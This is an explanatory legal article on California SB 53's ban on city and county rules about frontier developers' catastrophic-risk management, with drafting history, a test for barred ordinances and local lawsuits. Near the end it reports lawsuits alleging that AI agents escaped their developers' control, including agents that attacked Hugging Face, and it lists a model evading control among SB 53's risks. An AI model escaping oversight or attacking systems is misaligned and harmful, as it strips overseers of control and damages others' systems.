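# California SB 53's ban on city and county catastrophic-risk rules for frontier AI developers

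## What the ban says and how it entered SB 53

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a California law on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener carried the bill, the Legislature passed it in September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29. Its main part, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the companies that train such models to publish how they handle the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. The local ban is Section 5(f), a single sentence near the end of the bill. It cancels any rule that a California city or county has adopted since January 1, 2025, if the rule specifically regulates how these companies manage catastrophic risk.

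In the United States, Congress and federal agencies make law for the whole country, each state makes law for itself, and local governments make law for their own areas. California's local governments are its 58 counties, more than 480 cities and many special districts, which run services such as water supply and transit. An ordinance is a law that a city council or county board of supervisors adopts, or that local voters adopt directly.

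When laws from two levels of government conflict, the higher one usually displaces the lower, which lawyers call preemption. The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution puts federal law above state and local law. Article XI, section 7 of the California Constitution lets cities and counties make regulations that do not conflict with the state's general laws. California courts find a conflict where a local rule duplicates state law, contradicts it, or enters a field that the Legislature has fully taken over. The Legislature can take over a field by implication, by regulating it so thoroughly that it leaves no room for local rules, or by stating explicitly that it is doing so. Section 5(f) is an explicit statement of this kind, which lawyers call express preemption.

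Section 5(f) preempts any local rule within its terms, whether the rule is stricter than SB 53, weaker, or identical. Some other express preemption clauses only set a floor, which lets a city go further than the state but not do less.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

The local ban uses key terms defined elsewhere in the statute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model with broad training data, general-purpose output and a wide range of possible uses. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (integer or floating-point), including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous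 calendar year.

Catastrophic risk has a longer definition. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
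- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature deliberately excluded some risks. It left out risks from model output that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, risks from what the federal government lawfully does, and harm from a model working with other software if the model itself played no material part. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The statute is more reliable than a summary for checking an ordinance against these thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, for example, gives the casualty figure as "50 or more", but the statutory figure is more than 50.

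Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety employees who report dangers or violations. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must review it every year, add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency reports, and send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A large developer that breaks these rules, including its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The statute lets the company decide what the framework contains. The Assembly Committee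 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

SB 53 gives local governments almost no role, even apart from the ban. Only the Attorney General, not a city attorney, can sue for the civil penalty. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but the list doesn't include cities or counties, and the reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The exception is an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which the developer must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, which may well be a local police or fire department.

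### Section 5(f), phrase by phrase

The sentence is about forty words long and most of them matter.

The ban, which uses the words "This act preempts," is in Section 5 of the six-section bill. Section 2 adds the developers' duties to the Business and Professions Code, Section 3 concerns a public computing cluster named CalCompute, and Section 4 adds the whistleblower rules to the Labor Code. Section 5 contains general clauses and is uncodified, meaning it belongs to no code, but it is just as binding as the rest. Someone who reads the transparency duties in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code will therefore not see the ban unless the publisher has printed it in a note. The official text is in chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025.

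The location also leaves some doubt about which definitions apply. Those in the Business and Professions Code apply "for purposes of this chapter", and Section 5(f) is outside that chapter. A court would almost certainly use them anyway, since "frontier developer" has no settled ordinary meaning. But the whistleblower chapter has its own definition of catastrophic risk, which covers harm from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those too small to be frontier models. The ban would reach further under that definition. The Business and Professions definition seems to fit better, because its chapter forbids a developer to mislead the public about "its management of catastrophic risk", which is nearly the same phrase as in Section 5(f), and the whistleblower chapter has no such phrase.

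The phrase **"any rule, regulation, code, ordinance, or other law"** covers every kind of formal local lawmaking, with "other law" included to cover laws that a city gives an unusual label. The Legislature listed only kinds of law and did not mention a city's purchasing decisions, contracts or statements of opinion.

The ban applies to "a city, county, city and county, municipality, or local agency." The phrase "city and county" describes San Francisco, California's only combined city and county government and the home of both Anthropic and OpenAI. "Local agency" extends the ban beyond elected councils to bodies such as special districts. The list does not include state agencies or the Legislature, and the Legislature can still add to SB 53 or replace it.

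The ban applies to local rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025, about nine months before the Governor signed SB 53 and a year before it took effect on January 1, 2026. A city therefore could not have avoided the ban by passing an ordinance in the summer of 2025, before the bill was signed. Section 5(f) does not cover ordinances from 2024 or earlier, though a developer could still challenge them under the general rules on conflict with state law. The Legislature gave no reason for the date, which is six days before Wiener introduced the bill. It may simply be the start of the calendar year in which the bill was introduced.

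The ban covers local rules "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers." The word "specifically" is its main limit, and most disputes about a particular ordinance will probably be over whether the ordinance meets that condition. The Legislature wrote "frontier developers" rather than "large frontier developers", so the ban also protects developers with $500 million or less in revenue. For these smaller developers, the ban removes local rules where the state has imposed only light duties. State law doesn't require them to have a frontier AI framework, and they face no civil penalty for violating the act's publication and reporting requirements, because that penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

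The phrase "with respect to their management of catastrophic risk" limits the ban to that subject. The ban doesn't cover local rules on other subjects, such as a frontier developer's hiring software, energy use or customer privacy.

### The clauses on either side

Section 5(f) seems at odds with Section 5(c), which makes the duties in SB 53 "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law" and provides that the act does not limit existing rights or remedies. A company that complies with SB 53 therefore still has to answer an ordinary negligence claim or a consumer protection suit. Taken alone, Section 5(c) would also protect city ordinances, since an ordinance is "other law", but Section 5(f) removes that protection from recent local rules aimed at frontier developers' catastrophic risk. The two clauses are consistent if courts follow their usual approach of letting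 a specific clause prevail over a general one.

Under Section 5(e), the act "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", as would be the case under the Supremacy Clause anyway. The words "to the extent" suggest that if federal law displaced only part of SB 53, the rest would stay in force. The local ban in Section 5(f) could in principle outlast the developers' duties, since it is a separate part of the act and nothing in the text ties the two together. Section 5(a) supports this reading because it makes the provisions severable, so if a court strikes down one, the others survive. Likewise, if a city defeated Section 5(f) in court, the developers' duties would remain in force.

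SB 53 also allows federal standards, but not city ordinances, however strict, to replace the state's incident reporting rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if it is substantially equivalent to the state's rules or stricter, and a developer may then follow the federal standard instead.

Under Section 5(b), courts are to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, and a developer might cite that clause for a wide reading of the ban. But the ban's purpose is hard to identify. Section 1 has sixteen findings, on innovation, transparency, whistleblowers, incident reporting and the dangers of advanced AI, and none mentions local government or conflicting rules. The closest is a finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary, but the Legislature's complaint there was about inconsistent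 reporting by developers, not inconsistency among regulators.

### Eight days in September

The ban was added late. When the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on May 28, 2025, the bill contained only the whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an entry in the news organization's legislative database, reproduces the bill's successive versions. Wiener added the transparency duties on July 8, and amendments on July 17 added a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The September 2 amendments removed the audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Section 5 of that version still ended at clause (e), without the ban.

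The September 5 amendments added clause (f). They also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of who must comply through regulation, leaving the Department of Technology to send recommendations to the Legislature. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and replaced public risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

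After that the bill moved quickly. According to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), from the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy, the Assembly privacy committee approved it 12 to 1 on September 11, the full Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 on September 13. By then the local ban had been in print for eight days. The privacy committee warned that "some advocates may not have had time to update their positions".

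The only official explanation for the ban is a heading in the committee's analysis for the September 11 hearing. The analysis lists thirteen changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including the end of the audits and of the Attorney General's rule-making power. The twelfth is "Preemption of local regulation of frontier models". A floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), repeats the heading among the recent amendments, also without giving a reason. The heading is broader than the clause it describes. Section 5(f) covers rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and many conceivable local regulations of frontier models would fall outside it. The Legislature voted on that narrower text, which is the obvious reply if a developer ever cites the heading as evidence that the Legislature meant to preempt all local regulation of frontier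 models.

Neither analysis identifies who asked for the clause. Both print excerpts from a joint letter by the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, three business groups that opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further. In the excerpts, the groups object to the focus on developer size, the treatment of companies that modify other people's models, the protection of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties, but they do not mention local rules.

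Not much follows from that. The letter discusses the bill "as amended September 5th", which already contained the local ban, so the groups had no reason to ask for it. The excerpt also omits the beginning and end of the letter, and it mentions an earlier letter of July 12, where such a request would more likely appear. The committee's heading indicates that Assembly staff regarded the ban as a concession to the bill's opponents, but it does not identify which opponent wanted the ban or whether any of them had pressed hard for it. If the ban was meant to win over the three business groups, it failed, since they kept their position after the amendment.

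The idea for the ban does not seem to come from SB 1047, Wiener's more demanding 2024 bill, which Newsom vetoed. The committee's summary of that bill covers a state board to oversee frontier models, safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down, outside audits, and penalties of up to 30 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, but no limit on local rules. This is weak evidence, because a summary can omit a minor clause. However, the committee compared the two bills and listed a ban on local rules among the changes to the newer one, so it would probably have mentioned a similar ban in SB 1047.

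### The likely model: the 2018 privacy act

The wording is a better clue to the clause's origin. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which the Legislature passed in 2018, gives people rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them. Its section 1798.180 of the Civil Code stops cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject. The two clauses compare as follows.

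| | SB 53, Section 5(f) | Civil Code, section 1798.180 |
|---|---|---|
| Declares a matter of statewide concern | No | Yes, in its opening words |
| Operative verb | "preempts" | "supersedes and preempts" |
| Kinds of local law | Rule, regulation, code, ordinance or other law | The same five, in the plural |
| Local bodies | City, county, city and county, municipality or local agency | The same five, in the same order |
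| Cut-off date | Adopted on or after January 1, 2025 | None |
| Link to the subject | "specifically related to" | "regarding" |
| Subject | Regulation of frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk | Collection and sale of consumers' personal information by a business |
| Location | Uncodified | In the Civil Code, alongside the duties |

The two lists contain the same five items in the same order, so whoever drafted Section 5(f) probably started from the privacy clause or from a template that both clauses share. The differences between the clauses are therefore probably deliberate. Two of them narrow the ban. The cut-off date spares older ordinances, and "specifically related to" requires a closer connection than "regarding" does. The missing declaration of statewide concern matters mainly to charter cities, which can sometimes resist state law in their own municipal affairs.

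The privacy act may also help explain the backdating. Most of that act would not take effect until January 2020, so cities could have passed their own privacy ordinances in the meantime. In September 2018 the Legislature passed a follow-up bill, SB 1121, that brought the local clause into force immediately. It said the urgency was needed because conflicting local laws on personal information would cause confusion. SB 53 had a similar but shorter gap between passage and effect, and a cut-off date in the past closes that gap without an urgency bill. If the drafter had the 2018 clause in mind, the concern about confusion probably carried over too, but the Legislature did not state that reason in 2025.

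The two acts are worded similarly but differ in substance. In 2018 the Legislature barred cities from regulating a field in which it was giving Californians enforceable rights, such as the right to have a business delete their data. The state's own rules in the field it closed to cities in 2025 are mostly about disclosure.

### The case for one statewide rule, and against it

The Assembly's analyses contain no direct argument about cities from either side. The 2025 debate over who should regulate frontier AI was mostly about states and the federal government, and readers have to infer the case for and against the local ban from the positions people took in that debate.

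The most quotable statement in favor of a single rule came from a letter by Anthropic, the only frontier developer listed as a supporter in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis. Anthropic wrote that it would rather see frontier AI safety handled federally than through "a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. It also valued SB 53 for putting competitors on equal terms. Presumably it would like several hundred sets of local rules even less than fifty sets of state rules, though it did not say so. The business groups made related complaints about other parts of the bill. They thought that a special whistleblower standard for one industry invited "confusion and inconsistency", and they worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the risk summaries that developers send to the state. Both complaints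 would be stronger against a set of local regulators, since documents could leak from each additional office that collects them.

The most useful material for the case against the ban comes from people who were defending California's right to act. In his veto message on SB 1047, which the committee reproduced, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially while Congress did nothing. Anthropic's point about not waiting for Washington rests on the same idea, that a lower government may step in where a higher one has left a gap. A city could make the same argument to the state about what SB 53 leaves out, such as outside audits or any minimum safety standard, but no one in the analyses does. Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group that has campaigned for local ordinances on surveillance technology, is listed as a supporter with no objection to the ban noted, but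 it had backed the bill since the spring and may be one of the groups that had no time to react.

Conflicting rules are less of a concern under SB 53 than under most statutes, because the state prescribes no particular safety standard and a local standard would have little to contradict. A developer could publish its framework for the state and also run whatever tests a city required. Section 5(c) already allows requirements from almost every other source of law to apply alongside the state's.

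The worry about too many regulators is harder to dismiss, because a developer trains a frontier model once and releases it everywhere. A condition that San Francisco set on training or release would in practice affect people across California and abroad, and if Los Angeles set an incompatible one, the developer could not satisfy both. But the other 49 states could raise the same objection to a California law on frontier models, and the Legislature passed SB 53 anyway.

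## How to tell whether a local rule is barred

Section 5(f) cancels a local rule only if the answer to all five of these questions is yes:

1. Is it a law or other binding rule, and not just a resolution that states an opinion?
2. Did a city, county or other local body adopt it on or after January 1, 2025?
3. Does it regulate frontier developers?
4. Does it concern their management of catastrophic risk?
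5. Is it specifically related to that management, or does it only touch on it along with much else?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the ban doesn't cover the rule. The rule may still be invalid, because state law can also displace local rules by implication. In American Financial Services Association v. City of Oakland (2005), the California Supreme Court struck down Oakland's ordinance on predatory home loans even though the state's lending statute did not expressly forbid local rules. A city defending an AI ordinance would have a better argument than Oakland did, because the Legislature limited SB 53's express ban by date and subject. Those limits would be pointless if the rest of the act already barred cities from regulating the whole field.

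### Law, local body and date

The ban does not apply to a council resolution that only urges Congress to require safety audits, because it makes no law. A document's title doesn't determine whether the ban applies, since councils also use resolutions to set fees and attach conditions to permits. A court would probably treat a resolution that ordered developers to do something as "other law". A city department's regulations plainly count as law.

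It is slightly unclear whether the ban covers local voter initiatives, because it applies to laws "adopted by" a city or other local body. In California Cannabis Coalition v. City of Upland (2017), the state Supreme Court held that a constitutional rule on when a "local government" may put a tax to the voters did not apply to taxes proposed by citizen initiative. Supporters of a local AI safety initiative could similarly argue that the ban does not cover laws adopted by voters. That argument would probably fail, because the Elections Code makes a successful initiative a city ordinance, and courts generally do not let local voters enact what state law forbids their council to enact.

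The ban's cutoff applies to the date a local rule was adopted, not the date it took effect. Most California ordinances take effect 30 days after the final vote, so one that a council passed in late December 2024 would have taken effect in January 2025, but the ban would not cover it. If the council amended it in 2026 to add a duty for frontier developers, the amendment would be new law and the ban could override it, probably without affecting the older text.

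### Who counts as a frontier developer

The ban is in Section 5 of SB 53, outside the chapter to which the bill's main definitions apply, so a court must decide whether the definition of "frontier developer" applies to the ban. A city could argue that it doesn't, because the California Legislature expressly adopted the Business and Professions Code definition in the whistleblower chapter but not in Section 5.

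That argument is weak. Without the definition, a judge would have to decide which companies are at the frontier of AI in a given year, and the Legislature is very unlikely to have wanted that. The Legislature also gave "frontier developer" the same meaning in both places where it defined the term, one of which is the whistleblower chapter. A court would almost certainly use that meaning for the ban too.

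The meaning of "catastrophic risk" is less certain, because the act defines the term twice and only the whistleblower definition covers a frontier developer's smaller models. For most ordinances, it doesn't matter which definition applies, but it can determine whether a rule on models just below the threshold is barred.

If a court applies the definitions to the ban, the ban's scope will change whenever the Legislature amends them. The Department of Technology must recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and then every year. If the Legislature raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, companies that had never exceeded it would stop being frontier developers, and Section 5(f) would no longer prevent cities from regulating them.

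### Catastrophic risk and the word "specifically"

SB 53 does not define "management", but its list of what a frontier AI framework must cover is a good guide. The ten topics include:

- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- using outside assessors;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves;
- responding to critical safety incidents;
- controlling the risks from models the company uses internally.

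A local rule that told frontier developers how to do any of these things would concern their management of catastrophic risk.

It is harder to tell whether SB 53 bars local rules about smaller harms. Suppose a city passes an ordinance about AI agents that break into local computers and cause $100,000 in damage. That is far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, so the ordinance, on its face, addresses a different risk. But a developer uses much the same safeguards to contain its agents whether the possible damage is small or enormous, so a local rule that required particular safeguards during training would also affect how the developer manages catastrophic risk. A court could uphold or strike down such a rule. It would be more likely to uphold the rule if the ordinance named the smaller harm as its purpose and its requirements were in proportion to that harm.

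"Related to" is a broad phrase in American law, so "specifically" must narrow it or it would add nothing. The most natural reading is that the ban covers rules that single out both frontier developers and catastrophic risk. One way to check a rule is to ask whom it would still cover if frontier developers were exempt. An audit rule for the largest models would then cover no one, while a general privacy ordinance would still cover many other businesses.

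Avoiding SB 53's terminology would not help a city much. Suppose an ordinance required "AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue" to have a plan for preventing mass casualties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of large developers under SB 53 at roughly five to eight. A judge could easily see that the city had described more or less the same companies.

The clause covers "any rule", which can mean one provision of a longer law. If a city passed a broad AI ordinance with one chapter on frontier model audits, a court would probably strike down that chapter and leave the rest.

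### Nine examples

| Local rule, adopted in 2026 unless stated | Does the ban cancel it? | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit for firms that train models above 10^26 operations | Yes | Almost certain |
| Report of any critical safety incident to the city's emergency office within 72 hours | Yes | Very likely |
| The same yearly audit, but for models at 5 × 10^25 operations | No for firms that have never passed 10^26 | Fairly sure; uncertain for frontier developers' smaller models |
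| Rule on all AI firms that covers frontier developers incidentally | Probably not | Moderately sure |
| Chatbot protections for minors | No | Almost certain |
| City buys AI only from vendors whose models have passed an audit | Probably not | Fairly sure |
| Business tax on AI firms | No | Fairly sure, if the tax only raises revenue |
| Data-center permit rule or moratorium | No | Almost certain |
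| Frontier model audit ordinance adopted in December 2024 | No | Almost certain, but a court could still find implied preemption |

The **yearly audit** is the clearest case. It closely resembles the requirement that the Legislature removed from SB 53 three days before adding the ban. Express preemption does not depend on a conflict, so a city could not save its ordinance by arguing that the audit conflicts with nothing in state law, even though that may well be true.

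The **72-hour report** is nearly as clearly barred if the ordinance uses SB 53's term "critical safety incident", because identifying and responding to those incidents is one of the framework topics. The city could instead require anyone whose AI system gains unauthorized access to a city computer to notify the city, regardless of the company's size or the amount of damage. That rule would probably survive because it is a general computer security rule. Or the emergency office could give developers a contact address and ask for reports, which requires no law. Developers can send SB 53's 24-hour warning of life-threatening incidents to a local agency, and they are more likely to send it to an office that has already contacted them.

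An ordinance with a **lower threshold** is harder to assess. A company that has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, but has never begun a training run above 10^26, is not a frontier developer, so Section 5(f) does not protect it from a city's rule, however strict. A frontier developer may also have smaller models, and whether the ban covers rules on those models depends on which definition of catastrophic risk the court applies. Under the Business and Professions definition, it does not, because they are not frontier models, but under the whistleblower definition it does. If the ordinance covers every model from 5 × 10^25 operations upward, the part that applies above 10^26 is almost certainly barred. A careful drafter would therefore exempt frontier developers entirely.

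Even that version could face a claim of implied preemption, and each side could quote the Legislature's findings. A developer would cite the finding that the state should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as a deliberate choice to leave those companies alone. A city would argue that the field is still open, because the Legislature also found that such companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The developer would reply that "additional legislation" means state legislation.

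An example of a **rule on all AI firms** is a city requirement that every company operating AI agents within its limits carry liability insurance. It would cover a frontier developer only because it is an AI firm, and it would work just as well if no frontier developer existed. It is less clear whether the ban covers rules that are general in form but matter mostly for catastrophic risk. For example, if a city required every AI firm to test its models for help with biological weapons, the rule would be a nuisance for a small company with a scheduling app, but only a few frontier developers would do serious testing.

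**Local chatbot protections for minors** deal with harm to individual children, such as encouragement of self-harm or sexual conversation, not mass-casualty incidents. The statute to check them against is SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, under the ordinary rules on conflict with state law.

The **December 2024 ordinance** falls outside the ban because of its date alone. A developer challenging it would have to argue implied preemption, and the cut-off date would weaken that argument because the Legislature chose to cancel recent local rules and leave older ones in place. San Francisco did adopt an AI ordinance in late 2024, but it requires an inventory of the AI tools that city departments use, so the ban would not cover it whatever its date.

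### Buying and taxing

A purchasing rule is more vulnerable to the ban than it looks. If the council adopts it by ordinance, it is a recent law, and if it requires an audit for catastrophic risk, it covers the subject the ban forbids. The city can argue that it is choosing what to buy, not regulating anyone.

Federal courts have accepted that kind of defense in a similar setting. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air agency for the Los Angeles area, required fleet operators to buy cleaner vehicles, and engine makers sued under the federal Clean Air Act, which bars local emission standards for new vehicles. In 2007 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the rules as they applied to state and local governments' own fleets, because those governments were acting as buyers. The defense has limits. In Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould (1986), the US Supreme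 Court struck down a Wisconsin law that stopped the state from buying from repeat violators of federal labor law, because its purpose was to punish the companies. Both cases are about federal preemption, and a California court would not have to follow them in reading a state clause. They suggest that a city could choose, as a buyer, to use only audited models, but that refusing to buy anything, even office software, from a company with an unaudited model elsewhere in its business would look much more like a penalty.

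One city is a small customer, which limits its influence over vendors. Cities can partly get around this by acting together. In 2023, San José started the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that share contract terms and a standard form on which vendors describe their AI products. A shared requirement for audited models would matter more to a vendor than one city's requirement, but it would also look more like regulation as it covered more of the market.

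A local business tax on AI firms is not barred, even if it singles out frontier developers, because it does not concern how they manage catastrophic risk. The California Constitution requires voters to approve any new local tax. The safe design is a tax on receipts or payroll, with the money going into the budget. If a city offered a lower rate to companies that pass a safety audit, it would be using the tax to enforce a safety rule, and a court would probably strike down the discount under Section 5(f) even if it left the tax in place. The city should be able to spend the revenue on its own preparations for an AI-related emergency.

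### Data centers and the 2026 votes

In 2026, cities have affected AI far more through land use than through any rule on models. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted data center ballot measures nationwide through November 13 and found that 46 of the 47 limited development. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on November 3 and Bloomberg's report that only one town voted for data centers that day.

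California's first citywide data center ban passed in June, when voters in Monterey Park, a city east of Los Angeles, approved Measure NDC. The vote was 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Neighboring Alhambra put a similar measure on the November ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Alhambra and Emporia Put Data Center Bans on the November 3 Ballot* (2026) says it would affirm a ban the council had already adopted and prohibit data centers in every zone of the city.

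Councils and county boards have acted without waiting for elections. In October, Oakland's council unanimously approved a 45-day moratorium on new data center approvals and San Francisco approved a similar one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *California Cities Pull the Plug on Data Centers* (2026), a republished CalMatters story. Los Angeles County postponed a vote on permanently banning very large data centers on its unincorporated land, and Santa Clara was preparing stricter rules on water and air pollution. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that local bodies in California had passed or proposed since June. State planning law generally lets a council extend a 45-day urgency moratorium to a total of two years by a four-fifths vote.

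None of these measures regulates model safety, as their terms show. The ballot question in Monterey Park, which *One Big Loser in the California Primary is Already Clear* reproduces, listed the purposes as protecting air quality, drinking water and public health and preventing effects on electricity and water rates. Alhambra defines a data center by its function: storing, processing and transmitting electronic data. According to McCauley, two measures due for a vote elsewhere in December use physical size: 25 megawatts of electrical demand in Mandan, North Dakota, and 2,500 square feet in Hollis, Maine. None of these definitions distinguishes a data center that trains a frontier model from one that stores bank records.

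The company that owns a data center is often not the one that trains the model, and training can move. San Francisco's moratorium does not prevent OpenAI or Anthropic from training a model in another state and offering it to San Franciscans. If enough places refuse data centers, computing will become scarcer and more expensive, which may somewhat slow AI development by careful and careless developers alike.

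A city could try to use its land-use power to get safety commitments. A crude way would be a permit rule that forbids training above 10^26 operations in the city without an outside audit. SB 53 would almost certainly bar that rule, because it is still an audit requirement even if it is part of the zoning code.

A negotiated deal is harder to judge. The American Edge Project, an industry coalition, promotes an "AI Community Compact", under which a community would get guarantees on electricity costs, local resources and early transparency in return for accepting a data center. A frontier developer that wanted a site badly enough might also agree to share its safety test results with the city. If the two sides put this in an ordinary contract, the city would have a good argument that it had adopted no law. But California cities approve formal development agreements by ordinance, so a developer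 that later regretted the promise could argue that the city had adopted it as law. The outcome would be uncertain, so the city should at least keep the safety terms in a separate contract.

### City attorneys in court

The ban applies to laws that local bodies adopt, not to lawsuits under state law, and Section 5(c) preserves existing remedies. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty under SB 53, but city attorneys can sue under two older, more general state laws.

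The **Unfair Competition Law** (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The city attorneys of San Francisco and of cities with more than 750,000 people (Los Angeles, San Diego and San José) can sue under it on their own authority. Full-time prosecutors in smaller cities need the district attorney's consent. A court can order the company to stop and can impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large if each misled customer counts as a violation. In Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court (2020), the California Supreme Court allowed Orange County's district attorney to seek relief for violations elsewhere in the state, and the reasoning seems to extend to city attorneys.

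**Public nuisance** covers conduct that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. Under section 731 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the attorney of any city where the nuisance exists can sue to end it, so small cities can use this claim too. In the best-known California example, ten cities and counties sued manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. A state appeals court upheld much of the judgment in 2017, and the companies later settled for $305 million. The paint in that case was already on the walls, whereas a city suing over a catastrophe that had not happened would have to persuade a judge that a developer's present conduct already unreasonably interfered with the public.

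The state brought both claims against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models carried out the attack over about two and a half days in July, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. So even the Attorney General, the only official who can seek SB 53's penalties,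 has relied prominently on laws that a city attorney could also use. If the court accepts the nuisance theory, city attorneys will be able to model their own suits on this one.

Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, under the same competition statute. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also concerns AI agents that escaped their developers' control. Unlike private plaintiffs, a city attorney does not have to show a loss of money or property from the unfair practice, which is an advantage when the harm is spread over the whole public.

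Following SB 53 looks like a weak defense to a nuisance claim, though a developer would probably argue that the statute now sets the rules. Civil Code section 3482 protects conduct from nuisance claims if a statute expressly authorizes it. SB 53 does not authorize anyone to train a model and only requires disclosures from those who do.

It is less clear whether a city attorney could sue under the competition law by treating a violation of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice. Courts often allow plaintiffs to borrow another statute in this way, even one that gives them no right to sue directly. A developer would point to the words "only by the Attorney General", but the Legislature attached those words to SB 53's civil penalty, not to every lawsuit involving the act. The city attorney has the better reading, under which a false public statement about catastrophic risk could lead to a city lawsuit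 with the competition law's smaller penalties.

A lawsuit would lose some of this protection if it depended on a new local law. California cities can declare by ordinance what counts as a nuisance, but Section 5(f) would cancel a 2026 ordinance declaring unaudited frontier training to be one. The city attorney would then have to rely on the state's general definition of nuisance.

San Francisco is the city most likely to try. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that generate fake nude images, and by February he had taken 22 such services to court (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). In December 2025 his office sued 11 food companies over ultra-processed food, using the same two claims as the OpenAI suit, unfair competition and public nuisance (Law360, 2025, *'Ultra-Processed Food' Makers Follow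 Big Tobacco's Playbook, California Says*). He has also joined the state Attorney General in a suit over computer code for 3D-printed guns (California Attorney General, *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*).

Chiu's office can also take on large technology companies. In 2026, the San Francisco City Attorney announced a $272.5 million settlement with Lyft over driver misclassification, which the office reached with the Attorney General, the city attorneys of Los Angeles and San Diego, and others. None of these cases concerns catastrophic risk from a frontier model, and the state's complaint against OpenAI does not list a city attorney as a co-plaintiff.

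### Whether any city has tried to regulate frontier models

It is unclear whether any California city or county has adopted or proposed a rule that Section 5(f) would cancel. The California Assembly's committee analysis lists the ban among the bill's amendments but doesn't name a local rule that prompted it. Lost Coast Outpost described only local data center measures in an October story, but the story was about data centers, so a proposal on model safety would have been outside its scope.

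California has more than 500 cities and counties, and a draft ordinance can fail in committee without press coverage. A city attorney or legislator who needs a firm answer would have to search municipal codes and council agendas back to January 2025, starting with San Francisco, where a local rule would matter most.

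## Whether a charter city could overturn the ban

San Francisco could adopt an audit ordinance for frontier developers despite SB 53's Section 5(f), wait for a developer to sue, and argue that the California Constitution does not let the Legislature override the ordinance, but it would probably lose. The outcome depends on Article XI of the constitution. Section 7 limits what any city or county can do, and section 5 partly exempts charter cities such as San Francisco.

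### The rule for every city and county

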